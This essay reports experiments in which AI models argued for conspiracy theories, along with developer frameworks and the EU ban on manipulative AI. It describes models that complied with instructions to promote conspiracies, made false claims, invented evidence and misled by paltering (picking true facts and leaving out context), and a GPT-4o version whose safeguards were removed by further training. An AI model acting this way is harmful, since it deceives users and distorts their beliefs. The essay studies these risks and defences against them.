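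On average, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one. In the first experiment, a version with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version promoted conspiracies just as readily, and its effects were similar, at 11.9 and 12.9 points. The truth did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

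In the third experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they allowed four newer models to invent evidence. The table covers only the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the conspiracy.

| Model | Attempted to promote it | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
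| GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

The accuracy instruction cut the harmful effect by about 60% compared with ordinary GPT-4o and left the effect of arguing against conspiracies statistically unchanged. It worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations the model did not promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it had 64% of its earlier effect, or roughly 7.6 points. By that rough calculation, weaker arguments account for a little more than half of the improvement and refusals for the rest. (The researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, so this comparison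 isn't randomised.)

An accurate assistant can still mislead. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the third experiment, belief in the conspiracy rose by about five points. The model chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would have made them harmless, a practice known as paltering. Fact-checkers would find little to flag in such a conversation. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini with about half their share of false claims, which suggests that an assistant doesn't have to lie most of the time to be persuasive.

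Corrections worked very well. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, covered exactly what each person had heard, and reached everyone, none of which a newspaper could do if it discovered a misleading chatbot six months later.

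People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the conspiracy, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok had promoted the conspiracy, the share who would post in favour rose by about nine points, and neither increase was significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that sharing something false will hurt their reputation. If so, covert accounts may find it harder to get real people to repeat a false story than to make them believe it privately.

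In the experiments, frequent AI users changed their beliefs less than others, while people who trusted AI more changed theirs further. But the measure combines shifts towards conspiracy beliefs with shifts away from them, so frequent users may have been harder to persuade of anything, including the truth. Nobody was assigned to use AI more often either, so the experiments can't show that frequent use caused the difference.

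### Why part of the defence falls to developers

Someone in one of these conversations heard roughly 12 checkable claims relevant to her theory and had no practical way to check them as they came up. A developer can change the model before the conversation starts. That protects people from their first encounter, without waiting for them to gain experience, and it also protects those who would never have learned to resist.

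The accuracy instruction also left the honest assistant about as effective as before, so it avoids much of the harm that making audiences more suspicious does to honest messages.

GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build this behaviour into a model that people already use. It argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to argue in favour, and refused outright in another 15.6%. All of the models in the fourth experiment have newer successors, so these figures show what is possible but are weak evidence of which company's models behave well now.

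These safeguards mainly stop other people from misusing a developer's model. They help much less if the developer itself wants to steer users, because it writes the instructions. A propagandist can also choose whichever model complies. Three of the four newer models did, and the first experiment used GPT-4o after further training had removed nearly all its safeguards. Anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could try to remove its safeguards in the same way. Developers can therefore protect the users of their own assistants better than they can protect the public from covert accounts and fraud, where the sender picks the model.

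### What developers promise to measure

Google and OpenAI have both written frameworks for severe risks from their models, but they have treated manipulation quite differently. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. In the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), dated April, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings during their interactions with it, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. The company describes the threshold as exploratory.

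Google DeepMind recommends moderate security against theft of a model's weights if the model reaches the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. It argues against stronger security partly because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly, and partly because of "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". In other words, the company expects society to defend itself well enough that stronger security wouldn't justify the harm to innovation.

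The evidence supports only part of that expectation. Social defences include spam filters, platform investigators and journalists as well as individual judgement, and some of these work well. Individuals learn much less reliably. Harm that builds slowly gives people time to respond only if somebody notices it.

OpenAI went in the other direction. Its first framework, a beta version from December 2023, named persuasion as one of four risk categories to track, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. To qualify for tracking, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

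- AI could plausibly cause it.
- Tests can measure it.
- It could be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It was not possible with earlier tools, at the same scale or cost.
- Its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI writes that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. Severity is the most obvious candidate, because it is hard to describe a realistic way for a persuasive chatbot to kill thousands of people, though one might do so by inflaming a conflict. Whether persuasion fails the last criterion is more debatable. Corrections reversed the harm in the conspiracy experiments, which suggests a remedy exists, but somebody has to know that people were misled and then reach them.

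OpenAI still prohibits using its products for political manipulation, investigates influence operations and supports technical standards that record where content came from. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to do part of the work but thought this was no reason to stop tracking the risk. He quoted the old framework's description of its highest danger level, a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. Such a model would be dangerous whether or not it met the new criteria.

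OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a risk again, though not in its main framework. It appears in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to assess the same four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. But OpenAI sets danger levels only for the other three. For manipulation, it prefers to monitor how people use a model after release rather than test beforehand how manipulative the model is.

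Monitoring can help with some kinds of manipulation. A company that sees one customer generate 500 fake personas can close the account, and no laboratory test would have predicted what that customer did. Monitoring works less well for persuasion in private conversations, because logs record what the model wrote but not whether the user believed it.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in February 2025, the ban covers a case only if it meets four conditions. First, someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. Second, the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Fourth, the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is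 reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In some ways the ban fits the evidence well. Nobody has to prove that a company intended to manipulate people, so the ban can apply to a model that picked up manipulative habits in training. It can also apply when people know that something is trying to influence them but can't resist it, which is important because recognising a tactic has often failed to stop it from working. Labelling a chatbot as AI doesn't automatically make it legal. The guidelines also cite a ruling under consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions, which could help authorities deal with paltering.

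The condition on harm narrows the ban considerably. A shopping assistant that hides its goal and triples sales of a sponsored novel has manipulated its users, but buying a disappointing novel doesn't harm them significantly. The guidelines mention physical, psychological and financial harm, and in some cases wider harm to society. Authorities should consider how many people a system affected and how small effects add up, but the effect on each individual must be significant. The ban therefore seems unlikely to cover a campaign that moved a million voters by two points each. Ordinary persuasion is lawful in any case, and the guidelines tell authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

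The Act's ban on harmful manipulation has survived a revision. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, a regulation published in July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5, both effective from 2 December.

### Whether the tests allow for audiences that learn

A test of manipulation can misjudge the long-term danger if it ignores how people learn. People may be easier to fool when they first meet a tactic than after a year of exposure, so the test would overstate the danger. But they may also trust an assistant that has been reliable for months more than an unfamiliar one in a laboratory, in which case the test would understate it.

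Google DeepMind's threshold refers to interactions over time, but its published test mostly measures short-term responses. Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which measured attitudes before and after participants talked to the model and included a comparison group that received information without AI. The experiments had real stakes, which makes their results more useful than those of many similar experiments, but the results still show only how people respond before they have had a chance to adapt.

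OpenAI could in principle notice through its monitoring when a campaign drops one tactic for another. Without also measuring the effect on the audience, it couldn't tell whether the campaign switched because people had learned to resist the old tactic or because its operators had found a better one.

Under European law, authorities decide whether a technique impairs people's decisions by considering its effect on a hypothetical average member of the group it targets. The Commission's guidelines borrow this test from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The court that set that standard has accepted that this consumer may still have cognitive biases. When a system tailors its manipulation to specific individuals, the Commission suggests considering its effect on them instead.

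This standard can account for people learning to resist a technique, but it includes no way to measure how much they have learned. If most people became good at resisting it, an authority could decide that the technique no longer impairs the average person, and those who hadn't learned would lose some protection. If authorities overestimated how much people had learned, everyone would lose some protection. The guidelines cite advice that authorities should draw on behavioural research, so authorities could use such research to check how well real audiences cope.

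A better test would bring the same people back every week for a few months. The model would use one manipulative tactic throughout with some of them and switch to another halfway through with others. The rate at which the first tactic loses its effect would give an estimate of r, and the first session after the switch would show how much of the resistance carries over to a new tactic. Telling a random half of the participants when the model had misled them would show how much that resistance depends on feedback. The model would also have to give sound advice in some sessions, because otherwise a group that had stopped listening to it would look the best protected.
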